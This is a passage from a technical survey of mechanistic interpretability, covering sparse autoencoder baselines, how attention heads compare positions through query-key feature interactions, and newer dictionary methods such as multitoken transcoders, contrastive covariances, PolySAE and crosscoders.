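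The looser version nearly matched fully trained SAEs. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on identifying a concept from one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French. However, these directions were not really random, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets training determine up to 36 percent of a direction's squared length. The editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62 when the decoder was fully frozen, so training clearly helped with editing.

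The one-latent test most resembles a search for a relational feature, and training helped least on it. In one setting, a BatchTopK SAE with a fully frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the trained SAE. One with a frozen encoder, which largely fixes in advance what activates each latent, still scored 0.65.

The benchmark may be too noisy to show small benefits of training. Chanin reran it on a fixed SAE and estimated that two single-run scores must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. A newer version with 113 datasets instead of 5 needs a difference of only 0.004. So the near-tie between trained and random dictionaries on the old benchmark does not show that they are equally good. But it means that a score of 0.70 for a "contradiction" latent would be unimpressive unless the same search on a frozen dictionary found no latent that scored as high.

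*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, also lists a control that randomizes the language model instead of the SAE. If a "contradiction" latent also appears in a language model with random weights, it probably reflects the text rather than anything the model learned to compute.

### Would a better dictionary help?

Defenders of SAEs can reply that the dictionaries had the wrong training data. General web text may contain few examples of a given relation, and only about a quarter of the images behind the excavator study's SAEs came from construction-site or excavator datasets. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) trained an SAE only on reasoning prompts and reports latents that are informative about the type of problem, but this does not show that any latent represents a relation. Suitable data may be necessary,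 but it was not enough when Ma and colleagues tested an SAE trained partly on reasoning data, for a version of Llama trained to reason. Inserted tokens activated 59 to 77 percent of its candidate latents, and none of the 40 others they examined survived.

A wider dictionary has room for rarer features, but it may also split a smaller dictionary's features into narrower ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that larger SAEs may learn narrower combinations to improve sparsity instead of adding missing concepts. A larger dictionary could therefore have separate latents for "Alice twice" and "Bob twice", and a search for one general latent for matching names could fail more often as the dictionary grew.

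The stronger reply is that relations may need several latents. Ma and colleagues say that their results don't rule out reasoning information spread over many latents. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports a similar result in a physics model, where a linear probe predicted large errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the tests for that property. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) treats the whole set of active latents as the unit of analysis. Overlap between these sets reflected which concepts people consider similar, though less well than the cosine similarity baseline.

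A classifier that can combine all 65,536 latents is itself a probe, and its success mainly shows that the reconstruction still contains the relation. The dictionary adds an explanation only if a few latents are enough to detect the relation, each keeps its meaning on new texts, and changing them changes the model's answer.

A probe is usually a more direct test for a relation that someone can already name and label. *Position* (2025) argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts instead. On that view, failing to find a latent for "contradicts" matters less, but any candidate relation found with an SAE needs the same checks for cue words and chance.

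## How do attention heads compare two positions, and do pairs of features explain it?

A search for a latent that represents a relation can fail because the relation exists only in an attention score. An attention head scores a pair of positions by multiplying information from one by information from the other. Scores computed separately for each position lack this multiplication.

Let x be the activation at the position that receives information, and y the activation at a position it could copy from. The head multiplies x by a matrix W_Q to get the query and y by a matrix W_K to get the key. The score is their dot product:

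score = (W_Q x)·(W_K y) = x·(Wy)

where W = W_QᵀW_K. (Most models also divide by a constant, which W can absorb.) The score is bilinear: it is linear in x if y stays fixed, and linear in y if x stays fixed. But it is not a sum of one score for x and another for y. If x and y are bits encoded as −1 or 1, and W is 1, the score is simply their product, so a single head can detect whether they match.

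### From activations to pairs of latents

To find out which properties a head compares, we can replace each activation with its SAE decomposition:

x = b + z₁d₁ + … + zₙdₙ + e

y = b + u₁d₁ + … + uₙdₙ + f

Here z and u are the latent strengths at the two positions, and e and f are the SAE's errors. Multiplying out gives

score = the sum over all i and j of zᵢuⱼMᵢⱼ + offset terms + error terms

where Mᵢⱼ = dᵢ·(Wdⱼ) is the interaction weight of latents i and j in this head. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call such a list of terms QK attributions. The interaction weights are the same in every prompt, while the strengths change. A dictionary of 10 million latents has 100 trillion pairs, but if 50 latents are active at each position, only 2,500 pairs contribute.

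The offset terms contain b on at least one side. If b is in the query and a latent is in the key, the term raises or lowers the key position's score regardless of what the query contains. If a latent is in the query and b is in the key, the term adds the same amount to every position's score, so it doesn't affect attention. Normalization and position encodings complicate this slightly. Apart from the error terms, only the terms that pair two latents can depend on how the two positions relate.

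Suppose the input is "The color of a banana is yellow?", and a head at "yellow" scores the position of "banana". If the "yellow" latent has strength 3, the "banana" latent has strength 2, and their interaction weight is 0.5, the pair contributes 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3. If the "banana" latent adds another 1 through the offset in the query and all other terms are zero, the score is 4.

Now the prompt has "red" instead of "yellow". The activation at "banana" doesn't change, because the color comes later in the text. The "red" latent also has strength 3, but its interaction weight with "banana" is −0.5, so the pair contributes −3 and the score is −2.

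The softmax function turns scores into attention weights by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their sum. If the only other position scores 0, "banana" gets e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or 98 percent, of the attention when the color is yellow and e⁻²/(e⁻² + 1), or 12 percent, when it is red.

Adding a second fruit shows that the head is making a comparison and does not simply respond to yellow. These are invented contributions for four pairs:

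| | "yellow" in the query | "red" in the query |
|---|---|---|
| "banana" in the key | +3 | −3 |
| "strawberry" in the key | −3 | +3 |

As with matching bits, adding a separate score for each word would give both diagonals the same sum, but here one sums to 6 and the other to −6. A perfect dictionary could have a latent for each of the four words and none for whether the color is right, because the head computes that only when it multiplies the query and key.

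### Why attribution graphs left comparisons out

An attribution graph diagrams how a model produced one output. Its nodes are active latents, and its edges measure how much each latent contributes to others in later layers. Ameisen and colleagues held attention patterns fixed to keep these contributions linear. In the banana example, such a graph would fix the attention weight at 0.98. It could show what the head copied from "banana", but it would have no edge for the effect of "yellow" on the weight, so it would leave out the comparison.

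The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues describes Circuit Tracer as still holding attention patterns fixed. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, found that SAEs trained on attention outputs were moderately useful in attribution graphs but didn't help explain how attention patterns form. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers newer graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with separate nodes for attention.

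Kamath and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, kept the graphs and added two kinds of information. QK attributions help explain why a head attended to a position. Head loadings show which heads carried information along an edge of the graph. For an edge from latent s at one position to latent t at another, the loading of a head is

zₛzₜ(dₜ·OVdₛ) × attention weight

where OV is the matrix that determines what the head copies. The loading is large if both latents are active, the head turns the direction of s into the direction of t, and the head attends strongly between the two positions.

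Computing loadings is difficult when an edge skips layers, because the information could have taken many routes. With 20 heads per layer, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, paths through one head in each of five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighboring layers. But contributions through the MLPs are then no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied.

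### Matching names and finding answers

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". This is an example of induction, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes as matching the current token with the token just before the one attended to.

The first stage fits this account. Heads at "Sally" attend to the "Aunt" before it, mainly because latents for first names in the query interact with latents for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." in the key. These heads then add the information that the previous token was "Aunt" to the activation at "Sally".

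At the second "Aunt", other heads attend back to "Sally". Their attention scores come from a general tendency to attend to names and a more specific tendency to attend to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the researchers removed the latents for names of aunts and uncles from the keys at "Sally", but only when computing the attention scores of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

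They had to change 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads to get this effect. They guess that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later one makes up for it. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes.

A longer name shows that one head can make several comparisons at once. In "Aunt Mary Sue … Aunt Mary", the latent for "Mary" in the query interacts with the latent for "the token after Mary" in the key, and latents for names of aunts and uncles interact with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", are weak. The head must therefore use at least two independent channels. If it compared only a single number from each side, the contribution from query latent i and key latent j would be a product pᵢrⱼ, and two strong terms p₁r₁ and p₂r₂ would make at least one of the cross terms p₁r₂ and p₂r₁ strong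 too.

A head can also match different words. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in the same model that matches rhymes. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The strongest interaction is between a latent for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The rhyme determines where the head attends, but the head copies only the line break.

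In a multiple-choice question, the attention score depends on a relation the model has already worked out. Kamath and colleagues asked a model when World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. In the heads that carry "B" to the final position, a query latent for being about to answer a multiple-choice question interacts with "correct answer" latents in the key. The offset in the query also interacts with the "correct answer" latents, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. When the researchers weakened the "correct answer" latents on B and strengthened them on A or C, the effect on the model's choice supported this account.

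So the "correct answer" latent already describes a single position when these heads read it, and an SAE can find it there. The heads score each option separately, without comparing 1945 with 1776, and softmax favors the highest score, so the choice between options is separable. The harder relation is between 1945 and the question. The graph suggests that "correct answer" comes from latents for 1945 as the end of the war and for the end of World War II, but SAE errors hid the inputs from other positions, so Kamath and colleagues could not trace it further.

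### Is a banana yellow?

In the study's clearest comparison, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues looked for but did not find clear evidence that the model first recalls the color of a banana and then compares it with the color in the question, which would be an obvious way to answer.

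They worked backward from the answers. "Yes" depended on "correct answer" latents, which received input from a latent for plausible properties of things. "No" depended on latents for false statements about equalities, which received input from a latent for discordant statements. Each of these latents was active in only one of the two prompts.

Both the "plausible properties" and "discordant statements" latents received strong input from the position of "banana". The latents at that position included some for bananas and many for nouns in general. The source latents differed somewhat between the two graphs, but the differences did not explain why one graph led to "plausible" and the other to "discordant".

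The head loadings did explain it, because different heads carried the information in the two prompts. Kamath and colleagues call them concordance heads and discordance heads. Both kinds compare the color in the query with "banana" in the key, but with opposite signs:

| Interaction | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| "yellow" with "banana" | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
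| "red" with "banana" | Lowers the score | Raises the score |

When the color fits, a concordance head attends from "yellow" to "banana", reads latents there, and writes "plausible property" at the position of "yellow". When the color doesn't fit, a discordance head attends from "red" to "banana" and writes "discordant statement". An SAE in a later layer can then find the result of the comparison.

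To test the circuit, Kamath and colleagues strengthened one "red" latent and weakened one "yellow" latent in the inputs to the queries of both kinds of head on the "yellow" prompt. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" at moderate steering strengths. Because the intervention changed only the query inputs, this is good evidence that where the heads attend depends on the color.

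In other tests, scaling the output of one concordance or discordance head was enough to change the answer, and scaling several had a stronger effect. Turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads took more steering than turning "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one discordance head can be enough to reject it. A person can likewise reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 from its size alone. The difference might also arise because the two kinds of head write outputs of different sizes.

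The same heads also check arithmetic. The model answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". At "23", the query contains latents for numbers that are 5 apart. In concordance heads, these latents raise the score for a key that contains "5" and lower it for one that contains "6". Discordance heads do the reverse. Here too, Kamath and colleagues saw no clear sign that the model computes the sum and then compares it with 23. It seems to detect that 18 and 23 are 5 apart and check that interval against the second addend. The interval is a relation between two numbers, but by this point a latent at a single position represents it.

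The researchers found no clear evidence that the model computes a separate representation of the expected answer before the head compares the two positions. This doesn't show that the model skips that step, since SAE errors could hide it. The distinction between computing the answer first and comparing directly is also not sharp. For "yellow" and "banana" to raise a head's score, the head must turn "banana" into a key that points in a similar direction to the query for "yellow", and one could describe that key as the expected color.

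The heads may check for agreement more generally. Across many pairs of latents, interaction weights tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads. The eigenvalues of W, which are computed without latents, show the same tendency. If Wv = λv, a direction v that both activations share contributes λ‖v‖² times the product of its strengths in the two activations, so it raises the attention score when λ is positive and lowers it when λ is negative. Kamath and colleagues report detailed results for only a few prompts and call their conclusion preliminary.

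Luger and colleagues tested a similar head in Claude 3.5 Haiku on many more examples. This head tends to attend from one place to another that doesn't belong with it. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, though one of the five is in another country. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Picking a city at random would select the foreign one 20 percent of the time.

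In the residual stream, vectors for a country and its own cities had an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head turned them into queries and keys, the average was −0.47, compared with about zero for cities in other countries. The negative similarity reduces the head's attention between a country and its own cities.

The results on ordinary text were less clear. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a". QK attributions showed a latent for Ivory Coast interacting with a latent for Zambia that an earlier head had written at "a". Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as expected if the head responds to mismatched countries. But when Ivory Coast was replaced with each of the 51 other African countries, the median attention was only 0.27, so a mismatch can't be the only reason for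 the original 0.87.

### Comparing a line with its width

Some comparisons depend on how far apart two quantities are. In text with a fixed line width, such as an old email, a line breaks before any word that would cross the right margin. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks. The model has to compare the number of characters already on the line with the line width to find the space left, then compare that space with the length of the next word. It receives only token numbers, which don't include character counts.

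The model estimates the line width from earlier lines and represents it at their line breaks. At each later token, it represents the number of characters since the last break. Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents for this count in a crosscoder with 10 million latents. Each covers a range such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and two or three are usually active at once. Together they trace a curve. Six dimensions capture 95 percent of the variation in the average activations for counts from 1 to 150.

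A simplified version with two dimensions shows what the curve is for. Place both counts and widths on a circle, with 2 degrees per character, and let a head rotate each count forward by 16 degrees, or 8 characters. For a count i and a width k, the score is

cos(2° × (k − i − 8))

which is highest when 8 characters remain. A count of 42 with a width of 50 scores 1, and so does a count of 72 with a width of 80. A count of 42 with a width of 80 scores only cos 60° = 0.5. The same head works for any width because the score depends only on the difference.

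This wouldn't work with points on a straight line. 42 times 50 is 2,100 and 42 times 80 is 3,360, so the score would be higher when the margin is farther away.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads, which they call boundary heads, that do something close to this rotation. They trained probes for each count and each width and compared the probes' directions. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between a count's direction and a width's direction was at most about 0.25, and was highest when the two numbers were equal. After the directions were multiplied by a boundary head's query and key matrices, the similarity reached nearly 1 and was highest when the count was a little below the width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

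A single boundary head cannot distinguish all the possible numbers of characters left before the margin. In the simplified version, the score is the same with 5 characters left as with 11, and one of the real heads gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 left. The model combines several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes these cases. The subtraction k − i is separable, but the model computes it by matching, with each head responding most strongly at a certain distance from the margin.

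The researchers first saw this comparison in QK attributions. The strongest key latent was active for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters, and the strongest query latent was active for a current count of 35 to 50. This pair shows which quantities are compared, but not how many characters are left. For example, its ranges include a count of 35 with a width of 60, which leaves 25 characters, and a count of 50 with a width of 50, which leaves none. The precise comparison depends on how strongly the latents are active and on many other pairs.

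The result of the attention head's comparison appears in single activations, where later latents respond to how close the line is to its margin. The model represents the space left and the length of the next word in nearly orthogonal directions, so a linear boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't, without another attention head. On real data, such a boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

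Causal tests support the account. Replacing the part of the activation that represents the space remaining on the line changed whether the model predicted a line break. Some of the heads that count characters also attend to "@@", which marks sections in records of changes to code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose, without changing the line's length, drew these heads away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect.

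The latents were useful mainly for discovery. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching alone but made little progress, partly because they did not know that the model represents the line width only at line breaks. Even after they turned to latents, they could not tell many of them apart until they tested them on artificial text with known line widths. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports that automatic labels for SAE latents in open models often miss the latents' role in counting.

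Describing the comparison through latents also makes it look more complicated than it is. Ten latents on each side form 100 pairs in each head, but a single rotation gives nearly the same information. Gurnee and colleagues call this a complexity tax. They could avoid it because they knew which quantities to place on a curve. It is much harder to know this for something like the quality of an answer.

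### What the list of pairs leaves out

The terms of a QK attribution always add up to the attention score, even if the dictionary's directions are random and the error term is large. Evidence that the feature pairs describe what the head compares therefore has to come from interventions or from predictions about new prompts.

Even a correct account of one score may not explain where a head attends, because softmax makes each position's share of attention depend on the scores of the others. In the invented example, "banana" scored 4 and received 98 percent of the attention when the other position scored 0. If the other position scored 6, "banana" would receive 12 percent, with the same list of pairs. A head can also follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by giving A a higher score. Luger and colleagues point out that studying one pair of positions at a time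 cannot reveal this. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms, including negative ones, for every position, but have no automatic way to find which other positions matter.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, address competition directly with a method called ACC++, which doesn't use an SAE. It splits W into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key, so that the score is

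σ₁(x·u₁)(v₁·y) + σ₂(x·u₂)(v₂·y) + …

ACC++ then identifies which earlier parts of the model wrote along these directions. It removes contributions one at a time, starting with those that most affect the attention weight, until the weight falls below a threshold. Because it recalculates the softmax at each step, a contribution counts only if it raises one position's score relative to the others.

This gave much smaller circuits than an earlier version that ignored the competition. On a task where Gemma-2-2B had to work out which of two people received something, the average number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215. But the connections were not always easy to interpret. Descriptions written by a language model passed a statistical test for 63 percent of the connections in GPT-2 Small and 31 percent in Gemma-2-2B. The test was lenient, since a description only had to fit a connection's strongest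 examples more often than it fit random text.

Many models use rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. The interaction weight between two latents therefore changes with the distance between their tokens, so "yellow" and "banana" could interact differently if more words separated them. Franco and colleagues apply the rotation to the activations first, which lets them use one W per head at every distance. Kamath and colleagues left position out of their account of induction, though it should matter if several aunts appear in the same text.

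SAE errors matter more for pairs than for single activations. If the latents carry 80 percent of what a head reads at each position, pairs of latents account for only 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8) of the attention score. The other 36 percent involves an SAE error at one or both positions, and these errors have no labels we could use to interpret them.

There can also be too many terms to read, and a comparison may be spread over several heads. Jermyn and colleagues found indirect evidence of such spreading. When they restricted each learned attention unit to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same accuracy. A year later, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example of a behavior in a large language model that makes sense only when you look at several heads together.

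One head can also do several unrelated things. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that helps compute line width and found that it also connects the parts of long words and the two tokens of years such as 1776. In the year examples, QK attributions paired "1" in the key with the three remaining digits in the query, which suggested that the head handled every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that the attributions did not reveal even though they were right about the examples.

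Interaction weights don't depend on the prompt, so researchers can also study them without any text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) calculates the scores that pairs of latents in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 would produce in the next layer's heads. It identifies "query specialists", which direct nearly all their simulated attention to a few key latents, and "key hubs", which attract strong attention from several query latents. Descriptions based on the texts that activate a latent can miss these roles.

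Switching off a query specialist changed the relevant head's attention a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as switching off a comparable latent. For key hubs, the ratio was 9 to 37. Some of the largest ratios may be large mostly because the comparison latent had almost no effect. The simulation also treats each latent as the only one active at its position, but a real activation has many active at once. It can therefore show which latents are candidates for a comparison, but not which ones a head will use in a given prompt.

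In all these studies, people still did much of the interpretation by hand. Kamath and colleagues ranked the terms by size, read the labels of the largest and grouped similar latents before testing their hypothesis. *HeadVis* makes this faster, but Luger and colleagues could not write a precise enough description to test for the head that matches multiple-choice questions with correct answers. The head also matches other kinds of relevant content, such as labels in sentiment classification, using different latents each time. Its key matrix maps nearly orthogonal latents to similar keys, so a list of pairs can make one general comparison look like many specific ones. Methods that look directly for shared structure in queries and keys, such as the one in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, may be better at finding the general comparison.

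## Can a dictionary be built from interactions instead of single activations?

QK attributions start with a dictionary of single activations and multiply its latents together afterward. Other methods make the interaction the basic unit. Some pair a direction in queries with a direction in keys, while others describe a property that moves from one position to another. Some of these methods can't represent a relation like "same or different", because they only add two terms together and detecting a match requires multiplying them.

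### Directions that match

The method in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, by Andrew Lee and colleagues (2026), looks for the directions along which an attention head compares queries with keys. It needs no dictionary and no training. The researcher picks a property, such as color, and collects many queries q. Each comes with a key k⁺ from a position whose color matches and a key k⁻ from a position whose color does not. The method averages the products of their entries and subtracts:

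C⁺ = average of q(k⁺)ᵀ

C⁻ = average of q(k⁻)ᵀ

ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻

Suppose each query and key has two entries, one for color and one for shape, and each entry is −1 or 1. The product of the two color entries is 1 when the colors match and −1 when they differ. All the other products average to zero if shape is random, so ΔC has a 2 in the color-color cell and zeros elsewhere.

In a real head, a property can lie along any direction, and its direction in the queries can differ from its direction in the keys. A singular value decomposition of ΔC finds these directions in pairs, one for the query and one for the key, ordered by strength. The unit is therefore a small set of paired directions that the head uses to match one property between query and key. The number of pairs needed to account for 99 percent of ΔC's squared size estimates how many dimensions the property takes up.

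Lee and colleagues first tested this method on attention heads they had trained themselves. Each head had to pick one of 16 items, using two hidden properties that the query shared with the right item. The method recovered the number of dimensions of both properties as long as their combined total did not exceed the head's dimensions. When it did, the head represented the properties in shared directions and the estimates failed. Swapping two items' keys within both sets of recovered directions moved all the attention from one item to the other, while swapping random directions moved much less.

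Some heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attend to the items of a requested category in a list. For these heads, ΔC had a single pair of directions for each of five categories, such as fruits or animals. Swapping keys within these five dimensions moved much more attention from, say, a fruit to an animal than a random swap did, but not all of it.

The single pair of directions per category is limited evidence that the head compares queries with keys. All the prompts for one category asked for the same thing, so their queries were probably much alike. If the query hardly varies, ΔC is roughly the average query times the difference between two average keys, and such a product always has one pair of directions, whatever the head does. A head that scored each key separately for "is a fruit" would give the same result. The results for all five categories together are better evidence of a comparison,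 because queries for each category lined up with keys for the same category.

The results on binding avoid this problem because the matching position varied. The prompts put nine objects in labeled boxes and asked where one of them was. In heads that find the right box, matching by order took two or three dimensions and matching by word took nine or ten. Swapping either set of dimensions moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. The number of dimensions also leveled off as the number of objects increased. This suggests that the heads have a general way to match words, which a list of latent pairs would split into a separate match for each word.

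The method finds only relations that someone has thought to test. ΔC will also include anything else that differs between matching and mismatched keys. The property a researcher names may not be the unit the head uses, because properties often split further into independent components in the heads trained for the test.

### Replacing attention layers

The multitoken transcoder, which Jermyn and colleagues developed at Anthropic, learns to imitate an attention layer using latents that span two positions. Each latent has an encoder, which gives it a strength z(s) at every position s, as in an SAE. It also has a weight for each of the layer's heads, and these weights mix the heads' attention patterns into one pattern for the latent. At the receiving position t, the latent writes its direction d multiplied by

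the sum over all s of z(s) × [w₁A₁(t, s) + … + w_H A_H(t, s)]

where A₁(t, s) is how much head 1 attends from t to s, and w₁ is its weight. One latent thus describes which property moves, which heads move it, and what it becomes when it arrives.

Many of the 100,000 latents for an 18-layer model had clean attention patterns. One attended to items that break a pattern, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Others attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which is a comparison between positions but still a separable one. With weights of 1 and −1, such a latent with strength 5 at the current token and 2 at the previous one writes the change between them, 5 − 2 = 3.

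Jointly learning what information moves between tokens and how it moves seems to make the results easier to interpret. When an encoder was instead trained as an ordinary SAE and each of its latents could pass through one head, the results were substantially harder to interpret than those of a multitoken transcoder with the same one-head restriction.

But a multitoken transcoder takes its attention patterns from the original model. It can show that a head picked out the odd 2, but not how the head found it. To explain the patterns themselves, Jermyn and colleagues tried what they call QK diagonalization. It learns one set of latents for queries and another for keys, and multiplies each query latent only by its partner:

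score = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + … + qₙkₙ

This comes closest to a dictionary of comparisons, since every term is a product of something in the query and something in the key. It has worked poorly so far, because the researchers struggled to reproduce attention patterns without allowing at least about as many active latents as the head has dimensions. Roughly a thousand induction latents accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many others they trained. Some of those latents were more general than a match between identical tokens, such as one for surnames and one for syllables in words that start with C or K. The researchers suspected that most comparisons need more than one number each from the query and the key, and they began testing latents that use several.

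OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, replaces the attention computation too. Its complete replacement models combine transcoders with He and colleagues' small attention heads, which each write one direction. According to the *Llamascopium* page on PyPI for its software, the team aims to make the whole language model sparse. For each small head in the Qwen3-1.7B graphs, Neuronpedia lists the query and key latents that contribute most to where the head attends, both individually and in pairs.

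Pairs of query and key latents matter because effects that depend on the pair can cancel in a single latent's total. For example, if "yellow" in the query adds 3 to a score through "banana" in the key and subtracts 3 through another key latent, its total contribution is zero. But even if the replacement matches the original model's outputs, it could attend to the right position for a different reason.

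### Rules and signals

Another approach is to describe an attention latent by the pairs of features that switch it on. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) trains an SAE on the output of each head in GPT-2 Small and looks for three kinds of rule. In a skip-gram rule, written "[If] … [then]", the output latent switches on when a latent for "If" is active at an earlier position and a latent for "then" is active at the current one. For this to happen, the pair must raise the attention score, and what the head copies from "If" must promote the output latent.

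About 100 such rules described most of the output latents well, although the fit was worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy, however. For each latent, it compared the 100 texts that activated it most with 100 random texts that didn't activate it. Random texts seldom contain near misses, such as "If" with no "then", and the test left out weak activations.

Absence rules describe what stops a latent from switching on. One latent responds to "://" followed by "com", but "twitter" suppresses it by drawing attention away from "://". If "://" has an attention score of 2 and a background position has a score of 0, "://" receives 88 percent of the attention. Adding "twitter" with a score of 4 reduces that to 12 percent, while "twitter" receives 87 percent. If the content copied from "://" contributes 1 to the latent's input and the content from "twitter" contributes −0.5, each weighted by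 its attention, the total falls from 0.88 to about −0.3 and the latent stays off.

Someone reading only the texts that activate this latent would probably miss the exception. Friedman and colleagues confirmed the effect in the first layer by adding distracting words to the start of texts, which lowered the activations. Their estimates of how many latents have a distractor range from over a quarter to a majority. They also found a few counting rules. For example, one latent activates more strongly when "games" appears several times.

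All these rules assume that one latent per position is enough to decide where a head attends. That assumption fails when some pairs of latents raise the attention score and others lower it. The rules also assume that the head copies the same feature that attracts its attention. A latent for "the previous token was an adjective" is a counterexample, because its head attends based on position but copies information about meaning.

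ACC++, the circuit-tracing method of Franco and colleagues, uses signals as its units. A signal is what one earlier component, such as a head or an MLP, writes along one of a later head's query or key directions. Signals show how one relation can feed into another. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads in GPT-2 Small write a signal at "Kelly" that an automatic label describes as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes the same feature at the final "to". A later head attends from "to" to "Kelly" because the features at the two positions match. Being second in a pair is a relation between names, but here it has become a property of one position, which attention can compare with another position.

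When the prompt names the recipient first, the same later head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern in mGPT, a multilingual model. The same heads processed English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals were specific to one language. We therefore can't tell what a head compares just from knowing that it makes the comparison.

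The automatic labels have a median accuracy of 60 to 70 percent, depending on the model, compared with 76 percent for labels of SAE latents in earlier work. ACC++ also can't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, though it can identify the MLP as the source. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where MLP neurons compute which of two numbers is larger, such a trace would miss the comparison.

### Multiplying latents within one activation

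Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add products to an SAE. The encoder stays the same, but the decoder also writes a direction for each pair of active latents:

x̂ = b + the sum of zᵢdᵢ + the sum of zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + a similar sum for triples

One of the paper's examples is "Starbucks", where latents for "star" and "coffee" are both active. An ordinary SAE only adds their contributions, while PolySAE can also use the product of their activations to add a direction, bᵢⱼ, for the brand.

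PolySAE processes one position at a time, so it only multiplies latents from the same activation. If a "Canberra" latent is active in the first answer and again in the second, PolySAE never multiplies the two strengths. It could help once the model has brought information about both answers into one activation. Suppose that activation has one latent for "the first answer is Canberra" and one for "the second answer is Canberra", and an MLP writes an extra direction when both are true. An ordinary SAE needs a third latent for that direction, while PolySAE can explain it as the product of the first two.

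Koromilas and colleagues tested how well one latent identifies properties such as a text's language or topic, but they did not test relations of this kind. Across four language models and three types of SAE, adding products raised the F1 score by about 8 points on average, with similar reconstruction error. The gain ranged from 0.7 points in one SAE for Gemma-2-2B to 12.3 points in smaller models.

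The evidence about the products is weaker. Their sizes had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the two latents were active together, so the products don't simply record common combinations. GPT-4o-mini rated 12 percent of 70,000 tested pairs as a very good match for the combined concept. The paper also reports steering GPT-2 toward a combined concept, such as the Keystone pipeline from "Canada" and "oil", by adding the two latents' ordinary directions, dᵢ + dⱼ. This worked better with PolySAE than with an ordinary SAE for 21 of 27 concepts, which suggests that PolySAE learns better single directions, but it doesn't test the products because the steering didn't use them.

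### Encoding two activations together

A crosscoder receives two activations at once. Researchers mostly use it to compare two models on the same text, but it could also take the activations for two different answers. However, the way it combines them makes it difficult to build a dictionary of relations. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), for example, each latent gets a separate score from each activation, and the crosscoder averages the two scores before applying BatchTopK.

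This is again a sum of separate scores followed by a cutoff, so a latent could respond when both answers are "Canberra", but no latent could respond whenever the two answers agree.

Crosscoders are more often used to find what is present in only one of the two activations. Each latent has a separate decoder direction for each activation, and if one of them is zero, the latent looks exclusive to the other activation. However, the sparsity penalty can also shrink a direction to zero when the feature is in both. Suppose a feature has size 3 in the first activation and 0.3 in the second, and the latent's strength is 1. A penalty of 1 on each decoder direction's length subtracts 0.5 from the first size and reduces the second to zero, leaving 2.5 and 0, so the latent looks exclusive to the first activation. A penalty of 1 on the combined length, √(3² + 0.3²), shrinks both in proportion and leaves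 about 2.5 and 0.25. TopK, which doesn't penalize size, can keep 3 and 0.3.

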